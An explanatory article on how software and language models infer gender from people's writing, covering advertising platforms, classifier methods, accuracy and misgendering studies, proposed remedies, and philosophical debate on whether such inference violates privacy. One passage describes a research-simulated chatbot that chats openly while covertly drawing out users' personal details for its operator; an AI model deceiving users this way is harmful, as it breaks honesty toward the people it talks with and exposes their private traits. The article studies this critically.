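# Inferring gender and other protected attributes from what people write: privacy, consent and fairness

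## How software guesses gender from text

Gender inference means estimating a person's gender from data in which the person has not stated it. When the data are things the person wrote, the task is part of author profiling, which also covers writers' age, native language, personality and other traits. The writing can be almost anything people produce while using a service, including posts, product reviews, private messages, search queries and chatbot prompts. A gender classifier is a program that assigns a gender label to a text or a person, usually "male" or "female" and sometimes with a probability. Gender is a protected attribute in most legal systems, meaning that discrimination law forbids certain unequal treatment because of it.

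### Who makes the guess, and why

Advertising is the best documented use. In *Gender targeting for promoted products*, Underwood (2012) announced that Twitter would let marketers aim advertisements at women or men. Twitter did not ask users for their gender, but would infer it from public signals such as profile names and the accounts they followed. The company, now called X, still infers gender. *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025) reproduces X's statement to users who have not specified a gender, which describes the one on file as "the one associated with your account based on your profile and activity".

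"Activity" covers much more than writing. X's *Data processing legal bases* lists the inputs to its inferences about age, gender and interests, among them location, clicks on links, cookies, data from advertising partners and the accounts a user exchanges direct messages with. X uses the resulting guesses for advertising, and also to rank the timeline and suggest accounts. X's *Geo, gender, language, and age targeting*, written for advertisers, says that X takes the gender some people enter in their profiles and extends it to others by "account likeness". The code is not public, as Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out, so an outsider cannot tell how much of any one guess comes from the words in a person's posts.

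Google can guess a person's gender without using their writing. Google's *About demographic targeting* gives the example of Sarah, who likes gardening. Most readers of the gardening sites she visits are women, so Google may put her browser in the "female" category. Google also uses the settings of people who are signed in, but it does not use the pronouns they enter in their accounts for advertising.

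A chatbot can guess a user's gender for a different purpose, to tailor its answers. This is called implicit personalisation when the model infers the gender from cues and nobody has stated it or asked for the adjustment.

Researchers infer gender to fill gaps in their data. *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews* (2020) used a text classifier to label reviewers whose user names didn't indicate their gender, and accepted a label only when the classifier's probability was at least 0.7. In *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text*, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues had two other kinds of user in mind: police with an anonymous document and no clear suspect, and companies that want to know what sort of person likes their products. Auditors who check whether a service treats women and men alike need to know each user's gender, and may have to estimate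 it where no record exists. None of this requires much expertise, because ready-made analysers have been on the web for years. *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data* (2023) examined three of them, uClassify, Readable and HackerFactor.

### What the labels record

Sex refers to the physical characteristics a person is born with. Gender identity is how people internally define their own gender, and gender expression is how they present it through clothing and behaviour. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues asked about 1,500 X users about each of these separately. Of those users, 3.1% gave a non-binary identity, 6.0% described their expression as non-binary and 0.2% reported being intersex.

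A classifier learns from labelled examples, so the meaning of its output depends on where the labels came from. Many come from profile fields. Argamon and colleagues studied 19,320 bloggers who had reported their own gender. *Through a Gender Lens* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2018) used data from 134,419 users of an Android keyboard app, who had also reported their own gender. The study used only two genders because of how the app's maker had collected the information. A profile field records how users describe themselves within the options offered, and they may take the question to be about identity or about sex.

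First names are weaker evidence because parents usually choose them with the newborn's sex in mind, some people later change them, and a user name may not be a name at all. Pronouns in a profile show how someone wants to be referred to, which is close to gender identity, but "they" fits neither label of a binary classifier.

On Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms, researchers have looked for users' gender in flairs, the short descriptions with which users introduce themselves in a particular forum. Gjurković, Karan and colleagues (2020), in *PANDORA Talks*, inspected flairs by hand and found a gender for 3,084 of their roughly 10,000 users; the rest had given none. Any classifier trained on such data learns from people who chose to disclose their gender, though its main use is to guess the gender of people who did not.

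Some gender labels are guesses. For *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) read 520 Reddit profiles, guessed each person's sex and scored their own certainty. A program that matches these labels agrees with careful readers, who could be making the same mistakes. An earlier Twitter study selected users by their links to sororities, fraternities and hygiene products. *Gender and Variation in Social Media* (2012) argued that this method could find only people with very specific kinds of gendered identity, which built assumptions about gender into the data before any analysis began.

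Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues write that gender classifiers usually take biological sex as their parameter. But hardly any of the research datasets record sex as a doctor would, and papers use the terms inconsistently. Gjurković and colleagues call the labels in their Reddit data "gender", while *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reuses the same labels as "sex". In practice, the output "female" means that a text resembles texts by people who were labelled female, often by themselves.

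### Stating, extracting, inferring, identifying

A trait is stated when a person supplies it as such, for instance by filling in a profile field. Extraction takes a trait from an explicit statement in running text, such as "I'm female". Gjurković and colleagues collected comments of that form. "My husband and I" explicitly states that the writer is married to a man. A program that extracts "woman" from it assumes that only women have husbands, so it mislabels men who do.

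Inference relies on cues that don't state the trait directly, such as a habit of phrasing or repeated posts about a hobby. The distinction between inference and extraction matters when researchers report success rates, because a program that finds "I'm female" in someone's history has done little more than a keyword search. Khan and colleagues therefore removed direct self-disclosures from their Reddit test data, which left 208 users and 93,591 comments.

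Identification means working out who wrote something. Argamon and colleagues distinguish their own task, profiling, from authorship attribution, in which an analyst has writing samples from several known candidates and asks which of them wrote the text. Profiling needs no candidates and produces a description that fits millions of people. However, Staab and colleagues cite an estimate that a few attributes, such as location, gender and date of birth, are enough to single out half of the US population, and they warn that someone could match inferred traits against public records such as voter rolls. The term "inferred identity" can be confusing, because X's *About personalization based on your inferred identity* uses it for linking browsers, devices and email addresses to an account, not for guessing gender.

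### A classifier built on word counts

The oldest of the three mechanisms in use is the easiest to inspect. In *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender*, Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni (2002) used 566 documents from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, with equal numbers by women and men in each genre. They turned each document into 1,081 numbers. These were the relative frequencies of function words (small grammatical words such as "the", "for" and "with") and the frequencies of parts of speech and common sequences of them, such as preposition, article, noun.

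The learning program then had to find a weight for each number. It started with neutral weights and went through the documents one at a time. Whenever it misclassified a document, it adjusted the weights, changing those of the document's most prominent features the most. It repeated this process over all the documents until it made no errors or the number of errors stopped falling. To classify a new document, the program multiplied each frequency by its weight, added up the results and checked whether the total exceeded a threshold. Its accuracy was measured on documents held back from training.

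A small example with invented figures shows why the adding up works. Suppose a forum has as many women as men, so that the odds of a writer's being a woman are 1 to 1 before anyone looks at the text. One word occurs in 20% of women's posts and 10% of men's. Another occurs in 30% of women's posts and 20% of men's. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives each word's likelihood ratio, which is 2 for the first word and 1.5 for the second. For a post that contains both words, Bayes' rule gives:

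posterior odds = prior odds × 2 × 1.5 = 3 to 1

Odds of 3 to 1 that the writer is female correspond to a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The classifier labels the writer "female" and is wrong for one in four such posts. The label also depends on the starting odds. On a forum with four men to every woman, the same post gives odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%, so the classifier labels the writer "male".

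Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each word then adds a fixed amount, its weight, to a running total. The first word's weight is 0.69 and the second's is 0.41.

Single cues in real data can be stronger than the invented ones. In Chen and colleagues' keyboard data, 87.4% of the people who used the emoji most informative about gender were women, compared with 53% of the whole sample, a likelihood ratio of about 6.

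Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the words occur independently of each other among women and among men. If every post with the first word also has the second, the second word adds no information, and the right answer is 2 to 1, or 67%. A method called Naive Bayes multiplies the ratios anyway, and Koppel and colleagues found that it classified only 64.4% of fiction and 60.9% of non-fiction correctly. Their own method, which fits all the weights together and can use combinations of words, reached 79.5% and 82.6%. In non-fiction, for example, women used "for" and "with" more often than men but used most other prepositions about equally often, so the count of other prepositions was useful only alongside the counts of those two words.

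The weights a model learns work best on the kind of text it was trained on. In fiction, men used "the" 520 times per 10,000 words and women 418 times. In non-fiction the figures were 611 and 614, so the word no longer helped to tell them apart. A model that Koppel and colleagues trained on fiction did barely better than chance on non-fiction. The survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015) found a milder effect in later work, where models lost accuracy when researchers moved them to a different dataset but still beat chance.

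Argamon and colleagues suspected that topic words generalize less well to other texts than grammatical words do. In their blogs, the content words that best indicated gender were "love", "boyfriend" and "mom" for women and "system", "software" and "game" for men, but they warned that such words might reflect the particular collection more than any lasting difference between the groups. A program that counts words also does not distinguish extraction from inference. It weights a word like "boyfriend", which comes close to disclosing the writer's gender, in the same way as a faint habit of style.

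Within about a decade, researchers moved from studying books to blogs to Twitter. Some linguists before 2002 had expected no difference between men's and women's formal writing, so the overall accuracy of about 80% that Koppel and colleagues reported was a surprise. *Effects of age and gender on blogging* (Schler, Koppel and colleagues, 2006) analysed tens of thousands of blogs, and *Discriminating Gender on Twitter* (Burger, Henderson and colleagues, 2011) built a large multilingual dataset of Twitter users. From 2013, teams competed regularly on the same data in PAN, a series of shared tasks. Its profiling tasks dealt mainly with age and gender, as Rosso recounts in *Author Profiling at PAN*. In the 2019 edition, described in *Overview of the 7th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2019* (Rangel and Rosso, 2019), teams had to separate bots from humans and then men from women. By 2023 GPT-4, a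 general-purpose model, had outperformed every earlier approach on PAN's 2018 profiling data, according to Staab and colleagues.

### A language model asked to guess

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Someone can use one to profile a writer without collecting labelled examples or training a model. In Staab and colleagues' procedure, the profiler gathers a person's comments, places them between fixed opening and closing instructions, and sends the whole text to an off-the-shelf model. The model returns a value for each attribute, such as "female" for sex, with its reasoning.

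The model improves on word counting because it can draw on what it learned in training. In one example, a commenter complains of waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the commenter is in Melbourne because the manoeuvre is a local peculiarity there. A word counter could use that clue only if its training texts included enough people from Melbourne who wrote about hook turns. Remarks about family roles, clothes, work or how strangers behaved provide similar clues to gender, and the model can interpret them in context, whereas the older classifier could only count words.

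Long posting histories are hard to analyze because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When Khan and colleagues submitted all of a user's posts together, the method failed for 7 of the 208 Reddit users. Their own system processes each post separately and records the people, things and relationships mentioned in it. It combines these records into a graph that links back to every source post, then queries the graph for one attribute at a time. For sex, the median prediction cited only 3.1% of the user's posts.

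A model can write a plausible justification for almost anything, so the posts it cites may not have produced its answer. Khan and colleagues tested this by deleting the cited posts, and the success rate fell much further than when they deleted an equal number at random. They also showed sets of posts to two annotators who did not know which sets the system had cited. The annotators found support for the predicted trait in 85% of the cited sets, but also in 33% of the random ones. People, too, can find evidence for a trait in a few random posts when they know what to look for.

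A chatbot can ask questions that help it guess personal details. Staab and colleagues simulated one whose public task was friendly conversation and whose hidden task was to draw out those details. After each message, it wrote a visible reply and a private note of its guesses for the operator. The user sees only the reply, but the guesses exist as text that the operator requested.

### An estimate nobody asked for

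The third mechanism needs no request and leaves no such note. An LLM converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of computation that mix in information from earlier words. Training at first adjusts the model only to predict the next piece of text. What comes next depends partly on who is writing, so activations that track the writer's likely age, region or gender improve the prediction. Training therefore tends to produce them even though nobody has labelled the writers.

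A chatbot runs the same computation on a user's message, so any trace of the user's gender in the activations is available to every later step, including the choice of words in the answer. In some languages, that wording can depend on the user's gender. To say "you are ready" in French, for example, the model must choose between the masculine *prêt* and the feminine *prête*, unless it rephrases the sentence.

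Experimenters can look for the model's estimate of a user's gender with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations instead of word counts. Probes have recovered users' apparent gender, but this proves only that the information is present. To learn whether the estimate affects the replies, an experimenter has to change it inside the model and see whether the replies change too. Users can't run either test, and a transcript of the conversation would not show them a guess they could object to.

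## How often the guess is right, and who is misgendered

Tests of guessing gender from text have produced scores from about 60% to well over 90%. The choice of model seems to explain only part of this spread, since OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o has scored at both ends of it.

### Reddit histories and parliamentary speeches

The high score comes from Khan and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to test three methods on their 208 Reddit users. The simplest, a direct prompt that Staab and colleagues introduced in 2023, did best, giving the right sex for 93.8% of users. That matches 195 of 208, so the figure seems to count as misses the seven users whose histories were too long for the model. If so, about 97% of the answers the model gave were right. Khan and colleagues' own graph-based system reached 88.5%. AutoProfiler, which works through a history in several steps, reached only 64.4%, mainly because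 it failed to finish for 64 users.

Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models single speeches from European Parliament debates and asked whether the speaker was male or female. The models scored between 60.0% and 65.2%, with GPT-4o at 61.0%. Men gave 59% of the speeches in the test, so a program that always answered "male" would have scored 59%.

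Despite these similar totals, the models made different errors. LLaMA-3.2, a small model that anyone can download, labelled 71% of the women as men and 18% of the men as women, so it answered "male" for most women and most men. Yang and colleagues conclude that language models tend to mistake women for men and that the commercial ones are fairer. But GPT-4o's separate scores for women and men imply that it mislabelled men more often, with about 46% of the men labelled as women and 29% of the women labelled as men.

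These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may well infer more from a long posting history, but a better model can't help much if a speech contains no trace of the speaker's gender.

### Why the scores differ

The Reddit users had written 450 comments each on average, while the parliamentary test used one speech at a time. More material means more chances of finding a cue to a person's gender. *A little bird told me your gender* (Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) summarises research in which one Facebook like predicted a person's gender with about 60% accuracy, five likes with 70% and 250 likes with 93%.

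Small samples of text can be just as uninformative. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the few posts that their system had cited as evidence, it recovered the user's age or sex in 51.9% of cases. With the same number of randomly chosen posts, it succeeded in 7.5%, a rate so low that the model presumably gave no usable answer most of the time.

Subject matter also affects accuracy. People on Reddit write about partners, clothes and family roles, and formal political speech often lacks such markers. Yang and colleagues add that irony and indirect criticism make the speeches harder to interpret. But formality can't be the whole explanation, because Koppel and colleagues' word-counting program classified 82.6% of non-fiction correctly in 2002. That program had trained on labelled examples of the same kind of writing, while the language models in the parliamentary test had none. Results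 also vary with the method, even on a single platform. Of two studies of tweets that the 2021 paper cites, one scored 62% to 68% depending on the algorithm, and the other, which also used hashtags and psychological measures, scored 80%.

Scores can be inflated when people state the attribute in their own comments. Khan and colleagues filtered out such statements, but with 450 comments per person, a single missed statement would let the model find the answer in the text instead of inferring it. A remark like "my wife and I" may also pass such a filter.

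An accuracy figure also measures agreement with a particular kind of label. The Reddit labels came from users' flairs, and the parliamentary labels came mostly from the pronouns in each politician's Wikipedia article. In *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a standard program that guesses gender from first names agreed with a research assistant's labels for 97.4% of a group of political scientists. But the assistant had judged their gender from public profiles, so the result measures how well the program predicts what a stranger would think. This problem is common. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test of how well six newer models judge authors' ages, notes that related studies use labels supplied by either the writers or another model. Its own test used ages recorded when the texts were collected.

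Neither the Reddit test nor the parliamentary one includes non-binary people. Khan and colleagues scored the answers against two options and kept only users whose flairs were consistent over time, which would also remove anyone who changed their flair during a gender transition. The 93.8% figure therefore covers only people for whom one of the two answers was right.

The 2023 audit *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data* tested three ready-made tools on large collections of Reddit comments and Tumblr posts, and it included non-binary writers. The tools were right only about half the time, and they labelled most of the non-binary writers' posts "female".

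### When one group is rare

A classifier can be accurate overall and still be wrong about many of the people it gives a particular label. In a forum with 100 women and 900 men, a classifier that is right about 90% of each group would correctly label 90 women. It would also label 90 men as women, so half of the 180 people it labeled as women would be men.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds that a user is a woman are 1 to 9, and the label "woman" has a likelihood ratio of 9 (90% divided by 10%), so the posterior odds are even.

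The label "man" is much more reliable on this forum. The classifier gives it to 820 people and is wrong about only 10 of them. Overall, the classifier is right about 900 of the 1,000 users, but a rule that calls everybody a man would be right just as often. Judging how reliable a label is therefore requires the error rate for each group and each group's share of the users, which a single accuracy figure doesn't provide.

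### What X users found in their settings

X shows users the gender it has on file for them, so they can check whether it is right. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues used this to test a commercial system, though one that relies on much more than people's writing. In November 2023 they recruited X users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The paper reports 1,523 respondents in its abstract and 1,553 in its methods section. About 61% were from Europe and 27% from Africa, and their average age was 31.

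The error rates come from about half of this sample, roughly 720 people who did not report having given X a gender when they registered. They logged in, looked up the gender on their account and said whether it was right. It was wrong for 72 of them, or 10%. Some may have forgotten that they had given X their gender. If so, X was repeating what they had entered, and its actual guesses were wrong more than 10% of the time.

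| Respondents | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 47 of 367 | 13% |
| Men | 25 of 355 | 7% |
| Women, without people who identify outside the binary | 26 of 339 | 8% |
| Men, without people who identify outside the binary | 13 of 341 | 4% |
| Straight | 24 of 457 | 5% |
| Not straight | 48 of 265 | 18% |
| Cisgender | 38 of 637 | 6% |
| Non-cisgender | 34 of 86 | 40% |

The figure of 38 wrong labels for cisgender respondents is a correction. The paper prints 52, but it also reports that 599 of the 637 had correct labels, which leaves 38 and matches the printed 6%. With this correction, the wrong labels add up to 72 in each of the three comparisons that cover the whole group. The comparison between LGBTQ+ respondents and everyone else also contains an error, but it cannot be corrected. It lists 429 correct and 22 wrong labels, a total of 451, for a group of 444 people.

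"Cisgender" usually describes people whose gender identity matches the sex they were assigned at birth. In the paper's statistical models, the term refers to gender expression, so the 40% may not be the error rate for transgender people.

The error rates of 13% for women and 7% for men fell to 8% and 4% when Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues left out everyone who identified outside the male/female binary. Those 42 people had received 33 of the 72 wrong labels. Running several tests raises the risk that one of them finds a difference by chance. Both versions of the gap between women and men remain statistically significant after Holm's correction for this risk, but not after Bonferroni's, which is stricter. The differences by sexual orientation and gender expression remain significant after both.

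Because these traits overlap, the paper also analyses them in a single model, along with age, continent and use of X. Gender expression still had a large effect, with the odds of a correct label about seven times lower for non-cisgender respondents. The effects of being female (p = 0.09) and of not being straight (p = 0.17) were no longer statistically significant. The paper suggests that gender expression may account for the effect of sexual orientation. If so, a gay man with a conventionally masculine expression would run little extra risk of a wrong label. With only 72 errors to analyse, though, the model could easily miss a moderate effect.

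All survey respondents then said whether Twitter should assume their gender. About a quarter were neutral, and 74% of the rest disagreed. Among people with a view, those who had found a wrong label had 37% lower odds of giving a more favourable answer than those who had not. Their odds were 68% lower on a question about being unable to remove gender from the platform. Women were more critical of the guessing than men were. People with correct labels were often indifferent, although some thought a mistake could hurt a transgender user.

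Respondents answered in their own words, and many brought up privacy or were surprised that X assigned a gender at all. One who had been posting mainly about research and politics wondered whether X considered those male activities. The researchers converted the answers into a scale by hand and did not calculate how well the coders agreed. The paper also gives two conflicting distributions for the question about removing gender. These results are therefore more trustworthy in their direction than in their exact size.

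To find the label on a computer, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues had to go through "More", "Settings and Privacy", "Your Account" and "Account Information" and then enter a password. They could not find it in the mobile app. They conclude that users struggle to find the label, but they base this on their own search. The survey did not measure how long people took or how many gave up.

An earlier pilot by some of the same researchers found a higher error rate. For the 2021 paper, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues recruited 109 people on Twitter over four days in May 2020, and 21 (19%) reported a wrong label. The pilot's smaller share of straight respondents explains little of the difference from the later survey, because their error rate was also higher in the pilot (13% against 5%). People who cared about the subject may have been more likely to respond to the researchers' tweet, and Twitter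 could have changed its system between the two surveys. The sample was also small, so the true rate among such users could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 28%. In the pilot, 61% of respondents did not know whether they had ever given Twitter their gender.

The pilot tested whether Twitter labelled gay men as women more often than it did straight men. It found wrong labels for 6 of 24 gay men and 2 of 25 straight men. The authors considered their hypothesis confirmed, but that was premature. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.14, so chance could easily have produced the gap. The pilot also lists wrong labels for three of four non-binary respondents, but gives the error rate as 100% rather than 75%.

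### Whether accuracy settles the matter

Misgendering means treating or labelling a person as a gender that is not theirs. Evidence from X suggests that it happens most to people who don't fit the two categories. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, argues that improving the classifier would not remove the basic wrong.

Keyes's argument grew out of a review of 58 papers on recognising gender from photographs of faces. Of these, 95% treated gender as binary, 72% as unchangeable and 60% as something visible in the body. Transgender people have a gender that differs from the one other people assigned them, which is evidence that self-knowledge determines a person's gender. Assigning gender by machine contradicts this even when the answer happens to be right. Keyes concludes that no system for "non-consensually defining someone's gender" can include transgender people without contradicting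 itself.

Keyes argues that errors that fall mainly on one group are discrimination, even if every algorithm makes some errors and transgender people are few. Keyes considers the discrimination worse when the group is already misgendered in identity documents, medical care and public toilets. Including more transgender people in the training data would reduce the errors, but the system would still be assigning gender.

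The point about bodies does not apply to text classifiers, which use words and topics, but the other two assumptions do. Most text classifiers offer only two labels. If a woman transitioned halfway through the ten years of posts a classifier analyzes, it may label her male based on her earlier posts.

The objection holds for non-binary people without any theory of self-knowledge, because a classifier that can only answer "woman" or "man" is always wrong about them. Making it more accurate for women and men doesn't change this.

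Transgender women and men can receive a correct label, so for them much depends on whether a company is "defining" their gender. A company can estimate what people would say about their own gender without claiming the authority to decide it, much as a pollster estimates how people will vote. If it treated the output as a fallible guess about self-description, it would not be contradicting itself, although people might still object to the guess. X comes closer to defining gender, because it records the guess as the account's gender and acts on it.

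People can be harmed even if they never open a settings page. One of the papers Keyes read proposes a billboard that shows cars to men and dresses to women. A transgender man who sees it switch to dresses as he approaches knows it has classified him as a woman. Keyes cites research linking misgendering to lower self-esteem and a stronger sense of stigma, but that research was about misgendering by people.

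*Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, 2018) reports interviews with 13 transgender people, three of whom worked in technology, about imagined systems that recognise gender from faces, bodies or voices. Seven thought that being misgendered by a machine would be worse than being misgendered by a person, three thought it would be the same and three thought it would be better.

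Those who thought being misgendered by a machine was worse than by a person gave several reasons. A person can be corrected on the spot, while a machine may offer no way to object. Some would take a computer's judgment as more objective, so it would hurt more. Another pointed out that a whole team must have approved the software. Those who thought it was better would blame the designers, or saw less intention behind a machine's mistake.

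The 2021 paper cites these interviews for the claim that many people find automatic misgendering more harmful than misgendering by a person. Seven people's responses to imagined scenarios are weak evidence for that. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave, several of which apply directly to a hidden label on a social media account. None of the 13 interviewees could think of a way automatic gender recognition would benefit the people subjected to it.

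### Possible remedies

Adding a third label lets a classifier recognise non-binary people, but because they are a small share of users, most of the people it labels non-binary can be women or men. *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data* trained a model on text by women, men and non-binary people, and it recognised the non-binary writers' text about 90% of the time. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 users are non-binary, about the same share as in the X survey. A classifier that finds 90% of them labels 27 correctly. If it also gives the label to 10% of the other 970 users, it mislabels 97 people, so 78% of those it labels non-binary are not.

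Correct labels can also be dangerous, because they can expose people who have not come out. Several of Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees feared this. Three labels would not cover everyone either, since non-binary people describe their genders in many different ways. One interviewee, a technologist, rejected the whole approach, saying "It's not even a matter of adding more categories".

Reporting a probability is more honest than reporting a bare label. On the forum with 100 women, a well-calibrated classifier would attach a probability of 50% to the label "woman", so its users would know that the label was as likely to be wrong as right. The method depends on the model's confidence being lower when it is more likely to be wrong. Yang and colleagues asked models to rate their own confidence, then measured how well the ratings separated women's speeches from men's on a scale where 50 is chance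 and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o scored highest, at 66.

A probability also allows uncertain cases to be left blank, as *Who Gets Counted?* does when a language model answers "Unknown". The people left blank may differ from the rest, which matters for research that uses the labels. A 70% chance of "female" also normally implies a 30% chance of "male", which leaves out anyone who is neither. An advertiser who has to choose between two advertisements will still turn the probability into a label.

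Letting users correct the label respects their authority over it. Hamidi and colleagues recommend that designers tell people when a system assigns them a gender, let them opt out and let them describe their gender in their own words. They do not call for an end to gender recognition. X allows some corrections, but users have to know that the label exists and then find it. The people X mislabeled have to do this work, and they can start only after X has acted on the mistake. Correcting the label also gives the company information that the user may have preferred not to disclose. Data protection law gives people a right to correct inaccurate data about themselves, but it is less clear how that right applies to a guess.

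The remaining option is not to infer gender at all, as Keyes recommends. The 2021 paper similarly recommends that Twitter ask people their gender and, if they decline to answer, not guess without their consent. Companies often don't need to know someone's gender. An advertiser who uses gender to predict who will buy running shoes could look for an interest in running instead.

Keyes allows researchers to use what people disclose about themselves, including the pronouns and terms they choose for their profiles. The objection is to software that replaces a person's own answer with a guess. But auditors who look for unequal treatment may have no record of users' gender, and guessing it adds measurement errors to their results.

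It is also harder to stop a chatbot from inferring gender than to stop an advertising system. An advertising company can delete the gender field and stop running the classifier, but a language model can estimate gender without being asked, so its developer still has to check whether that estimate affects the replies.

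## Whether guessing an undisclosed trait invades privacy

Many of the X users who looked up the gender listed on their accounts brought up privacy. A sceptic would say that X took nothing from them, because people post for others to read, and readers draw conclusions.

### The sceptic's argument

Applied to text, the argument has three premises:

1. The writer shared the text willingly.
2. Someone who may read a text may also draw conclusions from it.
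3. Knowing or believing something about a person does not in itself violate any right of theirs.

If all three are true, guessing a writer's gender doesn't violate the writer's right to privacy.

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends a strong version of the second premise, the "Inference Principle". It holds that anyone who has obtained information legitimately can infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Smith doesn't realise that this reveals a kidney problem, and he wouldn't want Tom to know about it. Tom combines what Smith said with what he once read in a textbook and draws the obvious conclusion. In another, Jones keeps telling his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data, finds that owners of that truck mostly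 vote Republican, and asks his computer about Jones. Mainz thinks that neither Tom nor Tim has violated anyone's privacy. A guess about gender has the same form:

- This user writes in a certain way.
- Most people who write in that way are women.
- So this user is probably a woman.

The sceptic should still accept that some privacy is lost. On the account Munch defends in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, people have privacy about a fact as long as others don't know it, so Smith has less privacy once Tom works out what is wrong with him. Mainz accepts that inferences can diminish privacy in this descriptive sense; the dispute is about whether they can violate a right.

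### What a writer gives away by posting

The first premise is true of most user-generated text, but it leaves out whom people were writing for. In 2014 the charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress or suicidal thoughts, without telling the people it monitored. Samaritans said the tweets were public, "so user privacy is not an issue". A petition against the app appeared within days, and Samaritans withdrew it for good nine days after launch.

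Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, trace the charity's reasoning to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued in 1975 that people who leave a private picture where others can hardly avoid seeing it, even by accident, have waived their right to privacy over it. Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody can waive a right by accident. If the neighbours argue loudly with the windows open, you can't help hearing them, but you still shouldn't listen closely or repeat what they said.

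Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, gives a different explanation of what was wrong with Radar. On this account, information about people should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Each flow has a sender, a recipient, a subject, a type of information and a "transmission principle", the terms on which the information passes. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to fix a leaking tap. She is the sender, the company is the recipient, the information concerns a tap, and she provides it to get an answer. If the company infers her gender from the question, the type of information has changed. If it then passes her gender to advertisers, the recipient and the terms have changed too. We can't tell from her willingness to ask about the tap whether she would accept the other two flows.

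*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five parameters to strangers who use language models to build profiles from public traces. It argues that the stranger violates the terms on which the information was shared, because people published it for a limited purpose and the stranger uses it for another. This approach is hard to apply because people disagree about the norms. A platform could say that everyone on social media now expects some profiling, and we can't use contextual integrity to settle the matter until someone has established what the norm is.

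Mainz can accept much of this, because the Inference Principle covers only information that someone obtained legitimately. Mainz concedes that companies have acquired a lot of personal data illegitimately, and that the principle doesn't cover what they infer from it. Mainz adds in a footnote that if Tom had asked about the dialysis because he knew what it would reveal and knew that Smith did not, he might have obtained the information by deception, and the principle would then not cover his inference. It also seems not to cover inferences made by the simulated chatbot that Staab and colleagues built to chat with people while secretly drawing out their personal details. It might also exclude inferences by a platform that encourages people to post without telling them what it will infer.

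### Whether an inference can be off limits

Rumbold and Wilson reject the second premise. In their main example, a famous actress called Annabel publishes her DNA online to promote genetic research. She doesn't realise that it reveals a rare disorder she wants to keep private. Brian, a researcher, finds the disorder in her data and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson hold that Brian has violated her right to privacy, because she did not mean to publish her diagnosis when she published her DNA.

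They accept the awkward consequence that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and tried to deduce her condition from her stories, he would infringe her right even if he never told anyone. They add several qualifications so that ordinary social life doesn't count as wrongdoing. Nobody has a duty to avoid a conclusion they can't help drawing. The right doesn't cover judgments of character, such as whether someone is wise or modest. Infringing a right can be justified overall, as when someone tells the family that a sister has lost her job so that they can support her. And people need to hold back only when they have reason to think the information was private and its owner would want to keep it so.

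Mainz thinks the qualifications don't go far enough. Suppose Tim already knows how truck owners vote, knows that Jones wants to keep his politics private, and knows that he won't be able to stop himself from inferring them from Jones's truck. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, Tim should look away when Jones drives home and cover his ears when Jones talks about the truck, even though Jones wants to tell him about it. Mainz also doubts that waiving a right has to be intentional, because if consent is an act of communication, people can communicate more than they meant to.

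The example of Tim is a good objection to a duty that governs what neighbours think, but a much weaker objection to a duty on companies, which can comply by not running a classifier. The point about consent also has limits, because the audience must be able to infer permission from what someone did. A user who chooses a neutral pseudonym and never mentions her gender is, if anything, communicating that she does not give permission.

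Mainz argues that whatever arises from an unobjectionable situation by unobjectionable steps is unobjectionable. He borrows this idea from Robert Nozick, who argued that a distribution of goods is just if it came about by just steps from a just starting point. But Rumbold and Wilson deny that inferring something about a person is always an unobjectionable step, so the argument assumes what they dispute. They also describe Creepy, a program that collects the locations attached to someone's photos and tweets and plots them on a map. One location reveals little, but a stalker could use the full map to find where the person lives and works.

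### Whether a belief can wrong someone

The third premise has wide support among philosophers of privacy. Thomson thought that we can violate people's privacy by looking at them or listening to them, but not simply by knowing something about them. Basu (2018), in *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, argues that people can wrong others by what they believe about them, not only by what they do. On this view, if a waiter believes that a customer will tip badly because of the customer's race, the waiter wrongs the customer even if the belief turns out to be true. Basu is especially interested in the "supposedly rational racist", who follows the evidence in a society where injustice has shaped it.

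*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* rejects this view. ("Doxastic" means "about belief".) In an example it discusses, someone at a party takes the only non-white guest for a waiter and asks for a drink. The paper grants that the belief seems more offensive than the request, but denies that beliefs themselves wrong anyone.

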